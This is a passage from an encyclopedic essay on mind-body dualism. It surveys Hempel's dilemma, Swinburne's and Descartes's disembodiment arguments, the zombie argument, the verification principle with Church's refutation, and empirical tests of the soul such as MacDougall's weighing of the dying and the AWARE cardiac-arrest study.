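In other words, any two regions that differ according to *T* also differ according to *U*. For example, if two boxes of gas differ in temperature or pressure, their molecules also move differently, so the theory of heat supervenes on the theory of molecules. The theory of molecules does not supervene on the theory of heat, because molecules can move differently in two boxes at the same temperature and pressure.

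Gyenis calls his view *empirical structure physicalism*. The "special sciences" in his argument are all the sciences other than physics, including psychology:

1. The current special sciences supervene on current physics.
2. Current physics supervenes on future physics.
3. So the current special sciences supervene on future physics.

The conclusion follows because supervenience is transitive. If future physics distinguishes everything that current physics does, and current physics distinguishes everything that psychology does, then future physics distinguishes everything that psychology does.

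Gyenis supports the second premise with the history of physics. He argues that physicists rarely give up an ability to tell situations apart, in reply to the common argument that they have abandoned most of the things they once believed in and so will probably abandon today's as well. They no longer believe in caloric fluid, for example, but they can still distinguish hot water from cold. One apparent exception is the N-rays that the French physicist Blondlot thought he could detect in the early twentieth century. A visiting physicist showed that Blondlot's method was unreliable, so physicists gave up only a false belief that they could detect something.

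Gyenis supports the first premise with a thought experiment about two closed rooms. Each room contains a woman who knows all of current physics but has never seen red. He supposes that physicists could find no difference between the rooms for ten minutes, and asks whether one woman could experience red during that time while the other does not. If both were asked over a loudspeaker whether their knowledge of red had changed, and one said yes and the other no, their voices would move the air differently, and physicists could detect that. He thinks physicists could also detect any other difference a psychologist could measure.

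This proposal avoids both sides of Hempel's dilemma. Physicists can register every difference that psychologists can measure even if current physics is incomplete. We do not have to know what future physics will contain, provided that physicists keep the abilities they already have. Gyenis allows that mental terms might enter a future physics, as "temperature" has entered current physics, and claims only that physicists could register the same differences without them.

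The test case shows the drawback. If the basic feeling affected what people said or did, physicists could detect the effect in the movement of the air. If it affected nothing, no psychologist could measure it. Either way, Gyenis's thesis could be true even if consciousness were as basic as charge. His argument about the two rooms would also work if a soul had caused one of the women to say yes. So interactionists and epiphenomenalists can apparently both accept the thesis.

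Gyenis grants that his thesis is not about what ultimately exists and that dualism could also be true. He tries to discourage accepting both with a version of Occam's razor, under which we should have little confidence that something exists in one place and not in another if there is no measurable difference between the two places according to any current theory. But this is a rule about evidence, so a dualist can dispute it without misunderstanding the word "physical".

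### The dilemma applied to dualism

Firt and colleagues do not try to solve Hempel's dilemma. They argue that it is no reason to prefer dualism, because the dilemma applies equally to any theory that explains what we observe by something underneath it, as physicists explain heat by the motion of molecules, and whose explanation is open to revision.

They divide dualism into a theory of matter, a theory of mind and an account of how the two are correlated. The theory of matter has the familiar problem with "physical". As for the theory of mind, they say current dualists make no predictions beyond those that physicalists make or that anyone could make by generalizing from experience. They take this as a sign that existing dualist theories are false or very incomplete. Better ones may come, but nobody knows what they will be like.

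Dualists could avoid the dilemma by saying nothing about the mind's underlying nature. Firt and colleagues accept that this "black box" dualism avoids it, but they find the view "so poor as to be unworthy of examination". Stairs's account of "soul" as a place-holder for something unknown is close to this view. Dualists could also claim knowledge of the mind's underlying nature that is not open to revision. Foster's claim that introspection reveals what a subject is would be an example, if it could be defended against the doubts about introspection.

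Dove and Elpidorou reach a similar conclusion by considering the word "mental". They illustrate the problem with a story, possibly untrue, about a lecture by the physicalist Herbert Feigl. When Feigl admitted that scientists had not yet explained qualia, the felt qualities of experience, Rudolf Carnap told him from the audience that they were beginning to do so with "the alpha factor". When Feigl asked what that was, Carnap replied that he would explain it if Feigl told him what qualia were.

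Their dilemma has the same form as Hempel's. If "mental" refers to our current understanding, that understanding is unreliable, because philosophers disagree about the most basic facts. Some deny that qualia exist. Some think the redness a person is aware of when looking at a tomato belongs to the tomato, while others think it belongs to the experience. In 1932 H. H. Price used the term "sense-datum" for something whose existence he thought nobody could doubt, but few philosophers now believe in sense-data. If "mental" refers to a final theory, we do not know which theory that will be. Panpsychists take the mental to be fundamental, while many physicalists take it to be real but derivative, so the candidate theories disagree about the point in dispute.

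They anticipate the reply that each of us has special access to our own mind, and answer that a person may always know when they are in pain without knowing what pain is. This is a fair point, and it applies to many arguments for dualism. Someone who argues that pain cannot be a brain process because of what pain is like must assume that introspection reveals enough about pain's nature to rule this out.

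Some of Dove and Elpidorou's examples prove less. They say that we don't know whether insects have qualia, and infer that we do not understand the biological conditions for having them. But this gap in our knowledge doesn't make the word "qualia" unclear, just as the word "water" is clear even though we don't know which distant planets have it. Dove and Elpidorou accept that everyday ideas of experience are a suitable place to start an inquiry. They do not present their argument as a defence of physicalism, and they think it also raises a problem for physicalists, who must say what depends on the physical.

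Buzaglo thinks dualism largely escapes Hempel's dilemma. One reason for taking the dilemma seriously is historical, since so many past theories were false. But the theories scientists abandon are mostly about hidden things, such as caloric fluid, and scientists keep the observations those theories were supposed to explain. Buzaglo thinks pains are more like rocks than quarks, because they are among the things we want to explain and nobody introduced them as part of a theory. A dualist can identify the mental through everyday talk of pains, beliefs and desires, which has changed little in thousands of years.

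Firt and colleagues object that choosing pain as a standard example of the mental assumes that pain is not physical. Buzaglo seems right to reject this objection. An enzyme can be a standard example of something biological and still be entirely physical. Likewise, dualists and physicalists can agree that pain is mental before they argue about whether it is also physical.

The other reason for worry is specific to current physics. It has unsolved problems, and solving them might put mental properties among the basic ones. Buzaglo says this would refute physicalism, because physicalists exclude such properties from the basic level. It would not be a problem for dualists, who already believe the world contains both mental and physical properties.

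This is true of what dualists care about most, but not of the label "non-physical". If "physical" means whatever future physicists describe, the basic feeling in the test case is physical, and a property dualist who called it non-physical was wrong. She could reasonably say that she was right about consciousness and only chose the wrong word. But then her view was really that nothing unconscious explains consciousness, not that consciousness is "non-physical".

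### What each side has to grant

Buzaglo's defence is weakest for the soul. He concedes that theories of "souls, spirits or thinking substances" may be open to the sceptical version of the dilemma, because they explain everyday mental life by something nobody observes. A property dualist can point to a pain as an example of what she means. To use the same defence, a substance dualist has to claim, with Foster and against Hume, that we are aware of the soul itself and not only of its thoughts.

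Calling the soul "non-physical" adds little to its definition until dualists say which sense of "physical" they are rejecting. They could mean that a soul has no microphysical parts, that it is fundamentally mental, or that no account of structure and dynamics could fully describe it. A soul might satisfy one of these claims without the others. For example, Hasker's soul, which emerges from a brain, could lack microphysical parts without being fundamental.

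Physicalists cannot define their view simply as trust in physics, because physicists might one day discover something that physicalists now deny. To rule that out, they need a condition like Wilson's, which uses the idea of the mental and is only as clear as that idea. They also cannot use the common complaint that dualists' terms are meaningless without exact definitions, because "physical" would then be meaningless too, and so would the claim that everything is physical.

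## Whether a conceivable disembodied mind is a possible one

Dualists who cannot define "non-physical" exactly can still describe a case in which an explosion destroys a woman's body, including her brain, and she goes on thinking. If that description makes sense, the idea of a soul is not contradictory in the way that the idea of a round square is. Descartes and Swinburne went further, arguing that because we can conceive of surviving without our bodies, we are already something other than our bodies.

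### Descartes's argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Descartes's argument in four steps:

1. It is conceivable that my mind exists without my body.
2. If that is conceivable, it is possible.
3. So it is possible that my mind exists without my body.
4. So my mind is a different thing from my body.

Descartes supported step 1 with the doubts that led him to call himself a thinking thing, since he could suppose that he had no body but not that he had no experiences. Step 2 relies on his principle that whatever we clearly and distinctly conceive is possible. Step 4 follows because nothing can exist without itself.

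*Swinburne's Hyper-Cartesian Dualism* (Cottingham 2021) revives an example from geometry that Antoine Arnauld used to object to his contemporary Descartes. A student may know that a triangle in a semicircle has a right angle without knowing Pythagoras's theorem, and might wrongly think the triangle could exist even if the theorem were false of it. Descartes might likewise have known that he was a thinking thing without knowing everything essential to him. Descartes replied that the student can only doubt that the theorem holds, whereas he himself could clearly and distinctly deny that a body was part of his essence. But a student who has never seen the proof may find it just as clear that the theorem could be false of the triangle, so Descartes needed some way to tell a clear denial from ignorance of a connection.

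Swinburne (2021), in *Response to Essays on Are We Bodies or Souls?*, argues that even if Descartes could exist without a body, it does not follow that he is a soul. Perhaps he needs either a body or a soul to exist, and at present he has only a body. Similarly, a bookshop could exist without a building if it sold books online, but that does not mean a bookshop with a building already has a website.

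Step 4 is also weaker than it looks. In *Swinburne on Substance Dualism*, Baker (2014) agrees that a person is not the same thing as her body, and thinks a person could survive a complete change of body. But Baker believes that a human person must always have some body, and does not believe in souls.

### Swinburne's version

Swinburne tries to close the gap by making the loss of the body sudden. If the bookshop burns down and goes on selling books without a moment's break, it must have had the website already. Swinburne (1996), in *Dualism Intact*, defends an argument of this kind that he first published in 1984. It uses four statements:

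- *p*: In 1984 I exist and am conscious.
- *q*: My body ceases to exist at the last instant of 1984.
- *r*: In 1984 I have a soul.
- *s*: I still exist in 1985.

Let *x* be any consistent statement about 1984 that is compatible with *p* and *q*, and let ◇ mean "it is logically possible that". The argument is:

1. *p*
2. For every *x*, ◇(*p* & *q* & *x* & *s*)
3. Not ◇(*p* & *q* & not-*r* & *s*)
4. So *r*

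According to premise 2, I could survive the loss of my body whatever else was true in 1984, but according to premise 3, I could not survive it if I had no soul. So "I have no soul" cannot be one of the statements that *x* stands for, and must therefore be incompatible with *p* and *q*. What happens to my body at the end of the year cannot affect whether I had a soul before then, so *p* alone rules out my having no soul. Since *p* is true, I have a soul.

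Descartes's four steps above concern only what is conceivable and possible. Swinburne adds the premise that I am now a conscious person, and claims that this is enough to make survival possible, whatever else is true of me.

Premise 3 depends on what Swinburne calls the quasi-Aristotelian assumption, that a thing continues to exist only if some of its stuff does. On this assumption, an oak can survive the gradual replacement of all its atoms, but not the sudden loss of all of them. Swinburne considers the assumption more doubtful than premise 2. Someone who thinks a later person is me if they have the right memories will say that I could continue to exist even if no part of me did. Swinburne replies that two later people could have those memories, as in Bennett's story of Smith. If the theory then counts only the closest successor as me, whether a certain man is me depends on whether someone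 else exists, which Swinburne finds absurd.

### Finding no contradiction and imagining a situation

Chalmers, in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, distinguishes two ways of conceiving something. We conceive of it *negatively* if we cannot rule it out by reasoning alone, and *positively* if we can coherently imagine a situation in which it is true. Before working out the answer, a person may find no contradiction in "47 × 83 = 3,911". But the answer is 3,901, so the statement could not have been true, and nobody has imagined a situation that would make it true. We can conceive of a flying pig positively, because we can picture one and keep adding details without finding a contradiction.

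Chalmers also distinguishes what seems conceivable at first from what would still be conceivable after ideal reflection. The false sum seems conceivable only until someone does the arithmetic. He argues that only ideal conceivability is a reliable guide to possibility.

In an early story of disembodied life, Swinburne imagines a man who finds that he can see and move the objects in a room without using any particular piece of matter to do so. Everitt (2000), in *Substance Dualism and Disembodied Existence*, divides this story into stages. First the man loses control of his body, and then his senses stop working. Neither is puzzling, since people do become paralysed, blind and deaf, and we don't conclude that they have no bodies. The difficulty begins when he sees the room without a body. We see depth because we have two eyes some distance apart, and we see what is in front of us because our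 eyes face forward. If he sees from a point in space, which way does the point face? Touch is harder still. A man with hands can feel that a block of wood is rough on top and smooth underneath, but it is unclear what would determine which surface a man without hands was feeling.

Everitt also considers the objection that a disembodied woman could not tell seeing from hallucinating. If she seems to see the kitchen sink, she is seeing it only if she is in the kitchen, and she has no body whose position would settle whether she is there. He rejects the objection because people with bodies also work out where they are partly from what they see.

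Everitt's questions make Swinburne's early story hard to imagine in detail, but they do not reveal a contradiction in it. They also apply only to disembodied perception, which Swinburne's later version does not require. In that version, he supposes that all causal contact between a person and their body stops, that the body then ceases to exist, and that the person's experiences continue for one more second.

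It is less clear how much of this shorter story we positively imagine. We can imagine the experiences, but they would seem the same if the brain were still there, so the storyteller has to add that the brain is gone. Chalmers is right that we can imagine absences, such as a world with no angels. But here we have to imagine both that the brain is absent and that the experiences are still somebody's, and we know nothing about that somebody except that they are having experiences. The story passes the negative test, at least at first sight. Whether it passes the positive test depends on whether, as Foster thought, we understand what a subject of experience is.

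Swinburne uses "conceivable" to mean "logically possible", so anything conceivable is possible by definition, but we can then be wrong about what we have conceived. He accepts that a story without apparent contradictions is evidence of possibility but not proof.

### Water and pain

Critics say that a mind without a body may be like water without hydrogen, which involves no contradiction but is impossible if water is H2O. Reflection alone could not have revealed this impossibility, which depends on a discovery in chemistry.

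Chalmers replies that a word like "water" has two kinds of meaning. Its *primary intension* determines what it refers to if an imagined situation turns out to be our own. Its *secondary intension* determines what it refers to when we hold the facts about our own world fixed and ask how things might have been.

Suppose the clear, drinkable liquid in lakes and rivers is XYZ, a compound other than H2O. If chemists found that our lakes had always contained XYZ, we would say that water is XYZ, so the primary intension of "water" picks out XYZ in that situation. But water is in fact H2O. If the lakes had contained XYZ, the liquid in them would only have resembled water, so the secondary intension does not pick out XYZ.

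People who imagined water without hydrogen were therefore imagining a possible world with a different liquid in its lakes, and mistakenly calling that liquid "water".

Chalmers argues that nobody can make this mistake about pain, because whatever feels like pain is pain, whereas something can look and taste like water without being water. The primary and secondary intensions of "pain" both pick out the feeling. The table compares "water" and "pain", using "C-fibres" for whatever nerve activity accompanies human pain.

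| Imagined situation | If it turns out to be our own | If it is only a way things might have been |
|---|---|---|
| XYZ fills the lakes | XYZ is water | XYZ only resembles water |
| Something hurts, but no C-fibres fire | There is pain | There is pain |
| C-fibres fire, but nothing hurts | There is no pain | There is no pain |

Cottingham doubts that we know the whole nature of pain by feeling it. A sailor can recognize a signal flag by its color without knowing what it is for, and pain may likewise have a role in a bodily signalling system that feeling it does not reveal. Swinburne answers that if "pain" referred to a hidden bodily state, a doctor could correct a patient who honestly denied being in pain. If anyone insists on that usage, Swinburne will call the feeling itself "fain" and make his argument about fains instead.

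This is a good answer about the meaning of the word. It helps Descartes and Swinburne less than it may seem, because they ask whether *I* could exist without a body, and "I" may work more like "water". If we suppose that an imagined situation is our actual one, "I" refers to whoever has the point of view from which we are imagining it, and that might be a bodiless thinker. But if I am an animal, "I" refers to that animal when we ask how things might have been, and a bodiless thinker with experiences like mine would be someone else. Howard Robinson, although a dualist, makes a similar point about Descartes in *The Revival of Substance Dualism*. He says that somebody could have a mental state just like mine and no body, but that it is only possible *as far as I know* that I am such a person.

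Swinburne holds that "I", unlike "water", is an "informative designator", a word that nobody can fully understand without knowing what it is to be the thing it refers to. Baker objects that she uses "I" perfectly well without believing that she is an immaterial substance. Cottingham grants that when I notice I am in pain, I cannot be wrong about *who* is in pain, but denies that this tells me *what* I am. Their objection seems right, because a man who wakes up with no memory in a dark room can use "I" correctly while he wonders what sort of thing he is.

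### The zombie argument

Kripke gave a disembodiment argument that does not use "I". It starts from the claim that a particular pain could exist without the brain state that physicalists identify with it. More recent discussion has concentrated on the reverse case of a body without a mind. A zombie, in this technical sense, is an exact physical duplicate of a conscious person that has no experiences. It complains of toothache, but nothing hurts. Chalmers argues as follows:

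1. Zombies are conceivable.
2. If zombies are conceivable, they are possible.
3. If zombies are possible, consciousness is something over and above the physical.
4. So consciousness is something over and above the physical.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers accept that zombies are conceivable, so most of the discussion concerns whether whatever is conceivable is possible. Polcyn argues in *Does the Conceivability of Zombies Entail Their Possibility?* that Chalmers has not justified the step from conceivability even to primary possibility. Zombies are possible in this sense if there is just one possible world where "there are zombies" would be true if that world turned out to be ours.

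Other physicalists say that the physical facts necessitate consciousness although nobody can work out why. Gertler calls this a "brute" necessity. She reports that dualists distrust it because they think everything except consciousness could be worked out from the physical facts, just as someone who knew enough about H2O molecules could work out that an ice cube keeps its shape in a glass. This makes brute necessities look like an exception that physicalists invented for one case, though it does not show that there are none.

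Chalmers himself concludes only that either materialism is false or consciousness is tied to the inner nature of matter, which physicists do not describe. He calls the second option Russellian monism and says that it is arguably a form of physicalism. His reason for allowing it is that even if "pain" has only one kind of meaning, words such as "mass" may have two. If "mass" refers to whatever inner property makes things resist being pushed, the zombie world we conceive of might contain a different property that does the same job, and so might not be an exact duplicate of ours.

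Neither option requires a soul. If zombies are possible, a body can exist without consciousness, but it does not follow that consciousness can exist without a body. A face, for example, can exist without a smile, but a smile needs a face. The zombie argument therefore supports at most property dualism. A property dualist can even hold that a disembodied mind is inconceivable, for example because a mind remains the same mind over time only through its relation to a body.

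### Does Swinburne assume the soul?

Alston and Smythe, in *Swinburne's Argument for Dualism*, published in 1994, made two objections to Swinburne. One concerns a shorter form of his argument:

1. It is possible that I exist without a body.
2. If I am now only a body, it is not possible that I exist without a body.
3. So I am not now only a body.

They suspected that step 2 seems true because readers confuse it with a weaker claim, that I cannot be only a body and exist without a body at the same time. Nobody can be a married bachelor, but a bachelor could have been married. Likewise, even if I am in fact purely material, I could have been partly a soul. Some physicalists now defend this view, called "contingent physicalism". *The Modal Argument and Bailey's Contingent Physicalism* is a recent dualist reply to one of them.

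Swinburne answers that being made of a certain stuff is not like being a bachelor. He cites Kripke's example that if a lectern is made of wood, that same lectern could not have been made of ice from the beginning. Similarly, if I am only a body, I could not exist without one.

This answer supports step 2 but weakens step 1. Someone who sees the lectern from the back of a dark hall and cannot tell what it is made of will find no contradiction in the idea that it is ice. To know whether it could have been ice, they have to find out what it is made of. If I am like the lectern, I have to find out what I consist of before I can know whether I could survive without a body, and I cannot learn this from a story in which I survive. Alston and Smythe noted that Swinburne would need a different notion of possibility to use such a reply, because he had defined "possible" as involving no contradiction.

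Their other objection concerns the longer argument. Premise 2 is that my survival is compatible with every consistent statement about 1984 that is compatible with *p* and *q*. If "I am purely material in 1984" is one of those statements, premise 2 is false. If it is not, then my being conscious already rules out my being purely material, which is what Swinburne set out to prove. Rostalska and Urbaniak, in *Swinburne's Modal Argument for the Existence of a Soul* (2009), call this the substitution objection and find it "quite compelling". They also say that a weaker premise gives a valid argument for the soul that escapes the objection, though validity doesn't guarantee that the premises are true.

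Swinburne agrees that no such statement can be compatible with *p* and *q* if his argument is sound. He replies that no argument will convince people who are surer that its conclusion is false than that its premises are true. He meant his argument for readers who have no firm view about mind and body, and he thinks most of them will accept the premises.

He is right that an argument is not circular merely because its opponents reject a premise. But a reader with no firm view has little reason to accept premise 2. She may find no contradiction in the story of survival and still think she might be purely material. To accept premise 2, she must agree that she could survive *no matter what* is true of her now, and she can't agree to that until she has ruled out being purely material.

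A critic can also use Swinburne's method to argue for a physical self:

1. I am now conscious.
2. Whatever else is true of me now, it is possible that every immaterial thing suddenly ceases to exist and I go on thinking.
3. That would not be possible unless I already had a physical part that could continue without a soul.
4. So I already have such a part, and it can think.

This argument and Swinburne's cannot both be sound. According to the critic's premise 2, I could think without a soul, but Swinburne concludes that nothing conscious could lack one. Yet the critic's story is as easy to imagine as Swinburne's. In it, all souls vanish at midnight, and people go on talking and feeling as before because their brains had always produced their speech and feelings.

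A dualist might try to break the tie by saying that a thinking brain makes no sense. Robinson says this, but Swinburne thinks it "is not obvious". He argues instead that any material thing that could think could suppose that its body suddenly ceased to exist while it was thinking, and would conclude by his own argument that it had a soul. But this relies on the premise that the critic's story puts in doubt. Most people find no contradiction in either story, yet at least one describes something impossible, so finding no contradiction in a story does not show that it is possible.

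### What a coherent description establishes

Even if disembodied thought turns out to be as impossible as a round square, we can still understand a story about it, disagree about it and say what would be different if the story were true.

The story also gives some reason to think that a disembodied mind is possible, though a physicalist who accepts brute necessities can reject that conclusion. Many materialists have conceded this possibility. Alston and Smythe mention J. J. C. Smart and David Armstrong, who held that mental events are brain events as a matter of fact, not logic. On their view, every actual mind is a brain, but there could have been minds without bodies.

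To get from there to the existence of souls, a dualist has to show that disembodied life is possible for *us*, and that it would not be possible unless we already had souls. Whether it is possible for us depends on what we are. A person who does not know whether she is a soul or a living animal cannot find out by imagining that she survives her body, so she needs other evidence.

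## Whether a soul must be testable

Any other evidence for a soul would have to come from observation. Between the two world wars, several scientists and philosophers argued that the claim that a body has a soul is meaningless if no possible observation could count for or against it.

### Bridgman's operations

The American physicist Percy Bridgman made the strictest version of the demand in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927). Before Einstein, physicists had talked about distant events happening at the same time without asking how anyone would find out. Einstein asked, and concluded that observers in relative motion can disagree about which events are simultaneous. To spare physicists another such surprise, Bridgman proposed that a concept "is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". On this view, the length of a table is whatever one gets by laying a ruler along it, and a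 question that no operation could answer has no meaning.

The claim "this body has a soul" is hard to match with an operation. A doctor can check a patient's pulse, pupils and reflexes, but none of these is a check for a soul. We could invent one by saying that a body has a soul if it answers when spoken to. The claim would then be clear, but it would mean only that the body answers, which physicalists don't deny. Dualists think that the soul *explains* the answer. Bridgman's rule excludes this, because it makes the operation the whole meaning of the word and not evidence of something further.

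### The verification principle

The Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists, applied a similar test to whole sentences. In 1932 one of its members, Rudolf Carnap, imagined someone who invents the word "teavy" and says that some things are teavy and others are not, but cannot name any observable sign of teaviness. Carnap thought that this word, like much of the vocabulary of metaphysics, had no meaning.

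A. J. Ayer brought this view to English readers in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). He held that a sentence is meaningful only if it is true or false by definition or if some possible observation is relevant to whether it is true. He concluded that someone who says a man has an imperceptible soul that lives on after his death has made no factual claim. But if "this body has a soul" is meaningless, then "this body has no soul" is meaningless too. A physicalist who accepts Ayer's principle therefore cannot consistently say that souls don't exist.

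Moritz Schlick, who led the Vienna Circle, disagreed with Ayer about survival after death. He said in 1936 that he could easily imagine watching the funeral of his own body, so survival was an ordinary hypothesis that one could verify by following the instruction "Wait until you die!" This test could confirm survival but never refute it, because nobody would be left to observe a negative result. The disagreement suggests that the verification principle does not settle the matter until we know which experiences a definition of the soul would lead us to expect.

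### Why philosophers gave up both tests

Words for dispositions, such as "soluble", caused the first trouble for defining words by what people do. Suppose we call a thing soluble exactly when the sentence "If someone puts it in water, it dissolves" is true. In standard logic, an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false, so, as Carnap pointed out, a wooden match that burned up yesterday without ever touching water would count as soluble. We can avoid this by saying that a soluble thing *would* dissolve if someone put it in water. But nobody can now put the match in water, so we are no longer defining the word by what people do. Dualists who say that a soul in dreamless sleep still has the capacity for consciousness are also describing an untriggered capacity, and critics can't call that meaningless without calling "soluble" meaningless too.

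Bridgman's rule also makes each method of measurement define a separate concept. A surveyor can measure a field with a tape or by timing a pulse of light. Bridgman accepted that these methods strictly define two concepts, which should have different names. But surveyors use both methods because they think both measure the same thing, and when the results differ they conclude that at least one is wrong. If each method defined its own quantity, neither result could be wrong. Researchers have looked for souls by weighing dying people and by testing whether they could see hidden pictures. Under Bridgman's rule, these would be tests for two different things, and success in one would not support the other.

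The verification principle had trouble with scientific laws. No number of observations could conclusively verify that all copper conducts electricity, because some copper would always remain untested. We could instead require that a sentence be refutable by observation, but then "somewhere there is a white raven" would be meaningless, since nobody can search everywhere. Carl Hempel noted that some sentences, such as "every substance has a solvent", fail both tests. We can't verify this one because we can't examine every substance, and we can't refute it because we can't try every liquid on any one substance.

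Critics also asked how the principle could pass its own test. It does not seem to be true by definition, and no observation supports it. Ayer replied that he meant it as a definition of "meaningful", but a dualist can refuse to use the word that way.

### Church's proof

Ayer needed a criterion that would admit laws of nature but exclude metaphysics. In 1936 he suggested that a sentence passes if, together with other premises, it entails an observation that those premises do not entail alone. Isaiah Berlin showed that every sentence passes this test. For example, "this body has a soul" passes because, together with the premise "if this body has a soul, the lamp is on", it entails that the lamp is on, which the premise alone does not entail.

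In the second edition (1946) Ayer restricted the premises by defining two kinds of verifiability:

- A statement is *directly verifiable* if it reports an observation, or if together with observation statements it entails a further observation statement that they do not entail alone.
- A statement is *indirectly verifiable* if together with other premises it entails a directly verifiable statement that they do not entail alone, and each of those premises is either true by definition or independently verifiable.

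The logician Alonzo Church refuted this criterion in a short review in 1949. Let *S* be any sentence at all, and let *O*₁, *O*₂ and *O*₃ be observation statements, none of which entails another. Now construct this sentence:

*D* = (not-*O*₁ and *O*₂) or (*O*₃ and not-*S*)

For example, *D* might be "either the lamp is off and the door is open, or the kettle is boiling and this body has no soul". Church's argument has four steps:

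1. *D* and *O*₁ together entail *O*₃. If the lamp is on, the first half of *D* is false, so the second half is true and the kettle is boiling. *O*₁ does not entail *O*₃ alone, so *D* is directly verifiable.
2. *D* and *S* together entail *O*₂. If this body has a soul, the second half of *D* is false, so the first half is true and the door is open.
3. If *D* does not entail *O*₂ alone, then *S* is indirectly verifiable, because *D* is a permitted premise.
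4. If *D* does entail *O*₂ alone, then so does its second half. In that case not-*S* and *O*₃ together entail *O*₂, which *O*₃ does not entail alone, so not-*S* is directly verifiable.

Either way, *S* or its negation passes the test. In the example, a boiling kettle and a body without a soul do not entail an open door, so step 3 applies and "this body has a soul" is verifiable. The same argument would work for sentences that Ayer considered obvious nonsense. A test that nearly every sentence passes cannot show that a sentence has a meaning, so this result does not help dualists.

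Other philosophers proposed repaired criteria. In *Criteria of Empirical Significance*, Lutz (2012) compares many of these and finds that several are equivalent or closely related. He also describes the search for such criteria as one of the main reasons the Vienna Circle's philosophy has a poor reputation.

### The demand that survives

A more modest demand is that a claim should make some difference to what we expect. Let *S* be the claim that people have souls and *E* some possible observation. Then *E* is evidence about souls only if

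*P*(*E* | *S*) ≠ *P*(*E* | not-*S*),

that is, only if *E* is more likely or less likely if people have souls than if they don't.

A claim must be testable for observations to support it, but it can be meaningful without being testable. Whether Julius Caesar sneezed on his tenth birthday makes no difference to anything we could now observe, but we still understand the question. Similarly, the claim that there is a soul that makes no difference to what anyone should expect is meaningful, but no observation could be a reason to believe it.

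What we should expect also depends on our other assumptions. Lutz argues that even intelligent design, the view that a designer produced living things, is testable in certain circumstances under one definition of testability. Some object that nobody would call it tested in those circumstances, but he answers that "testable" is too unclear a word for such intuitions to settle anything. The word is just as unclear when applied to souls, so it is better to ask what a particular definition of the soul predicts than whether "the soul" is testable.

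Mussolino treats belief in the soul as a group of scientific hypotheses, and compares the question of whether the soul exists to the question of how old the universe is. The comparison fits a soul that has weight, one that can leave the body and look around, or one that moves the body, if its action would leave physical traces. It does not fit Aristotle's soul, which is a form, because a form does not push or pull anything, as the essay in Public Discourse points out. But belief in such a soul adds no prediction to what biologists already expect of living bodies. The Samkhya witness does nothing at all, so a person without one would presumably behave the same.

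### Whether introspection is a test

Perhaps each of us can test for a soul by looking inward, but nobody else can repeat the test. Gertler, following Alvin Goldman, calls a method objective if different researchers could in principle use it on the same phenomenon and would get the same results. Introspection isn't objective in this sense, because only the person with a tickle can introspect it.

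A rule that allowed only objective methods would keep mystical visions out of science, but Gertler notes that it would also exclude much ordinary research. Doctors running drug trials ask patients how much pain they feel. A neuroscientist might learn to recognize tickles from brain scans, but only after people in the scanner had said when they felt a tickle. Most physicalists think scientists could eventually do without such reports, while dualists think they never could. Dualists add that a scientist who had never felt anything would not understand what the scans were detecting. If dualists are right, consciousness is unlike anything else scientists study, since nobody has to photosynthesize to understand photosynthesis. Gertler says this conclusion about methods does not entail dualism.

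It would therefore be unreasonable to dismiss introspection just because only one person can do it. But Gertler is discussing experiences, and introspection is much better evidence about experiences than about souls. Researchers can check reports of pain indirectly, for example by seeing whether patients on a stronger painkiller report less of it, but they have no similar way to settle the disagreement between Goetz and Hume about whether we are aware of a self. A thinking brain might well also seem to itself to be simple, since nobody experiences their own neurons as neurons. Unless a dualist can say how being a soul would feel different, introspection does not favor either view.

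### Weighing the dying

Duncan MacDougall, a doctor in Haverhill, Massachusetts, looked for a test others could repeat. He thought a personality that survived death would have to take up space, and so might have weight. Starting in 1901, he placed dying patients, in their beds, on a platform scale sensitive to two-tenths of an ounce, or about 6 grams. He published the results for six patients in 1907.

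| Patient | Reported loss | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¾ ounce (21 g), suddenly at death | None reported |
| 2 | ½ ounce (14 g), rising to just over 1½ ounces (46 g) | About 18 minutes passed between the last breath and certain death |
| 3 | ½ ounce (14 g), then another ounce (28 g) minutes later | The loss came in two steps |
| 4 | ⅜ to ½ ounce (11–14 g) | MacDougall rejected the result because the scale was badly adjusted and opponents of the work interfered |
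| 5 | ⅜ ounce (11 g) | After he added weights and removed them, the beam took 15 minutes to drop again |
| 6 | No usable result | The patient died while he was still adjusting the scale |

MacDougall tried to rule out ordinary explanations. Patients lose water steadily through breath and sweat, but he thought the drop at death was too sudden to be water loss. He lay on the bed himself and breathed in and out as hard as he could, and the scale did not move. He also weighed fifteen dogs as they died and found no loss.

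The popular belief that the soul weighs 21 grams comes from MacDougall's first patient alone. The other losses differed in size and timing, and some were not much larger than the smallest weight the scale could register. MacDougall also could not determine exactly when a patient had died, so he could choose which drop in weight to count. Another doctor, Augustus Clarke, suggested that the patients lost weight through sudden sweating, because the blood warms when the lungs stop cooling it. Dogs would not show this loss, he argued, because they cool themselves mainly by panting. MacDougall replied that blood that has stopped circulating cannot heat the skin, but he admitted that many more trials were necessary. In 2001 Lewis Hollander reported brief gains of up to 780 grams in sheep weighed as they died, which does not support the idea that something with weight departs.

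MacDougall's experiment could detect only a soul that has weight. Descartes would have predicted that the scale would not move, since he held that the soul takes up no space. Even if every patient had lost exactly 21 grams, MacDougall would have shown only that something with mass leaves a dying body, not that the thing that left had ever thought.

### Hidden pictures in hospitals

Ayer had a near-death experience like those that researchers later studied. In 1988 his heart stopped for about four minutes in a London hospital, and he afterwards remembered a painfully bright red light that seemed to govern the universe. He thought his brain had most likely kept working after his heart stopped.

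Cardiac arrest interests researchers because it seems to separate experience from brain activity. Angeli-Faez and colleagues (2025), in *Near death experience during cardiac arrest and consciousness beyond the brain*, explain that the brain activity involved in consciousness is vulnerable to a loss of blood flow. They add that a patient in cardiac arrest meets the main clinical criteria for death, though resuscitation can reverse the condition. Some survivors say they watched from near the ceiling as doctors worked on them. Psi Encyclopedia's *AWARE NDE Studies* mentions a man, one of 344 patients in a 2001 study, who correctly recalled what had happened to his dentures. Such stories are hard to assess afterwards because a patient may have overheard something or learned it later.

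Parnia, Spearpoint and colleagues (2014), in *AWARE—AWAreness during REsuscitation*, tried to set up a fair test in advance. They installed about a thousand shelves in 15 hospitals in the United States, Britain and Austria. Each shelf had a picture on top, visible only from above, and a different picture on the underside, to identify patients who had opened their eyes and looked up. Between 2008 and 2012 they recorded 2,060 cardiac arrests. Of the 330 patients who survived, 140 gave a first interview and 101 a second. Nine had a near-death experience, which the researchers defined as a score of at least 7 out of 32 on a standard questionnaire. Two of the nine recalled seeing and hearing their own resuscitation.

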